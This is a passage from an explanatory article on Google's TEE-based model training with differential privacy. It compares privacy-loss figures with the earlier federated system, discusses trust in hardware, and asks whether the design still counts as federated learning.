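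| Equivalent $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The figure of 0.641 assumes the same noise method as for the new model, so the two values are comparable. The values of $\varepsilon$ come from a standard conversion:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 means that one phone's data could make some results about 110 times as likely, and an $\varepsilon$ of 8.3 means about 4,000 times. With such a small $\delta$, these limits mostly describe extremely rare results, so they are less weak than they sound.

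The test used by Ngo and colleagues gives a better idea of the typical risk. Suppose an attacker knows every other phone's data and has to say whether one particular phone took part, when both answers are equally likely. With Gaussian noise, a zCDP of $\rho$ corresponds to a separation of at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$, which is 0.66 for the new model and 1.13 for the old one. The attacker would therefore be right at most 63% of the time with the new model and 71% with the old one, compared with 50% by guessing. In the test of secure aggregation without noise, the attacker was right about 99.5% of the time.

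Both figures apply to a single model. If Google trains several models on data from the same phone, the losses add up.

Most of the improvement comes from better scheduling. In the earlier system, one phone could contribute up to eight times over 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds in between. Because a separate run of the new system had all 11.8 million uploads before training started, the program could limit each phone to three contributions at least 1,822 rounds apart. That run reached a zCDP of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the earlier system would have needed a multiplier of 9.54 to reach the same zCDP.

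### What users still have to trust

Users of the new system have to trust the chip makers. Eichner and colleagues, who described the underlying design, argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. Their threat model excludes physical attacks on the processor and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory access. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly find side channels in TEEs and will probably find more.

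A successful attack on the hardware could also do more damage, because the server now holds people's examples instead of updates. The key service will decrypt them only for a limited time, such as 30 days, but Daly and colleagues say it enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis.

Google's one-message protocol for secure aggregation adds a second layer of protection inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the hardware's protection fails, an attacker still finds only encrypted values and their noisy total. Google has announced the protocol for statistics about Android's safety features, not for training models. The protocol computes sums, whereas the new training system has to process individual examples.

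The public log helps only if someone reads it. Outside experts can inspect the programs and check how they add noise, which they couldn't do with the earlier system. Google can still keep some of the processing of each person's data secret, as long as the public program handles each person's data separately and enforces the privacy limit afterwards.

Google has not yet used the system for models above 10 million parameters, and much larger models may need faster communication between the TEEs.

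### Whether this is still federated learning

The original definition requires training data to stay on the device, which it does not in the new system. Daly and colleagues had proposed a different definition in 2024. It requires that clients keep control over their data, which programs may use it and how those programs anonymise the results. It doesn't specify where the computation happens, so a server can do the training as long as it runs only approved programs.

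In plain FedAvg, the data stays on the phone, but the server may be able to recover it from the update. In the new system, the data leaves the phone, but if the hardware works as intended, the operator sees only models with a known limit on privacy loss. This gives stronger protection against a curious employee or a stolen server log.

But the new definition came from the company that was building the new system, and it applies an established name to something quite different. Control by the phone now means that its software checks a log before uploading, and the owner's main choice is still whether to take part. People who hear that Google trained a model with federated learning can no longer assume that their messages stayed on their phones.
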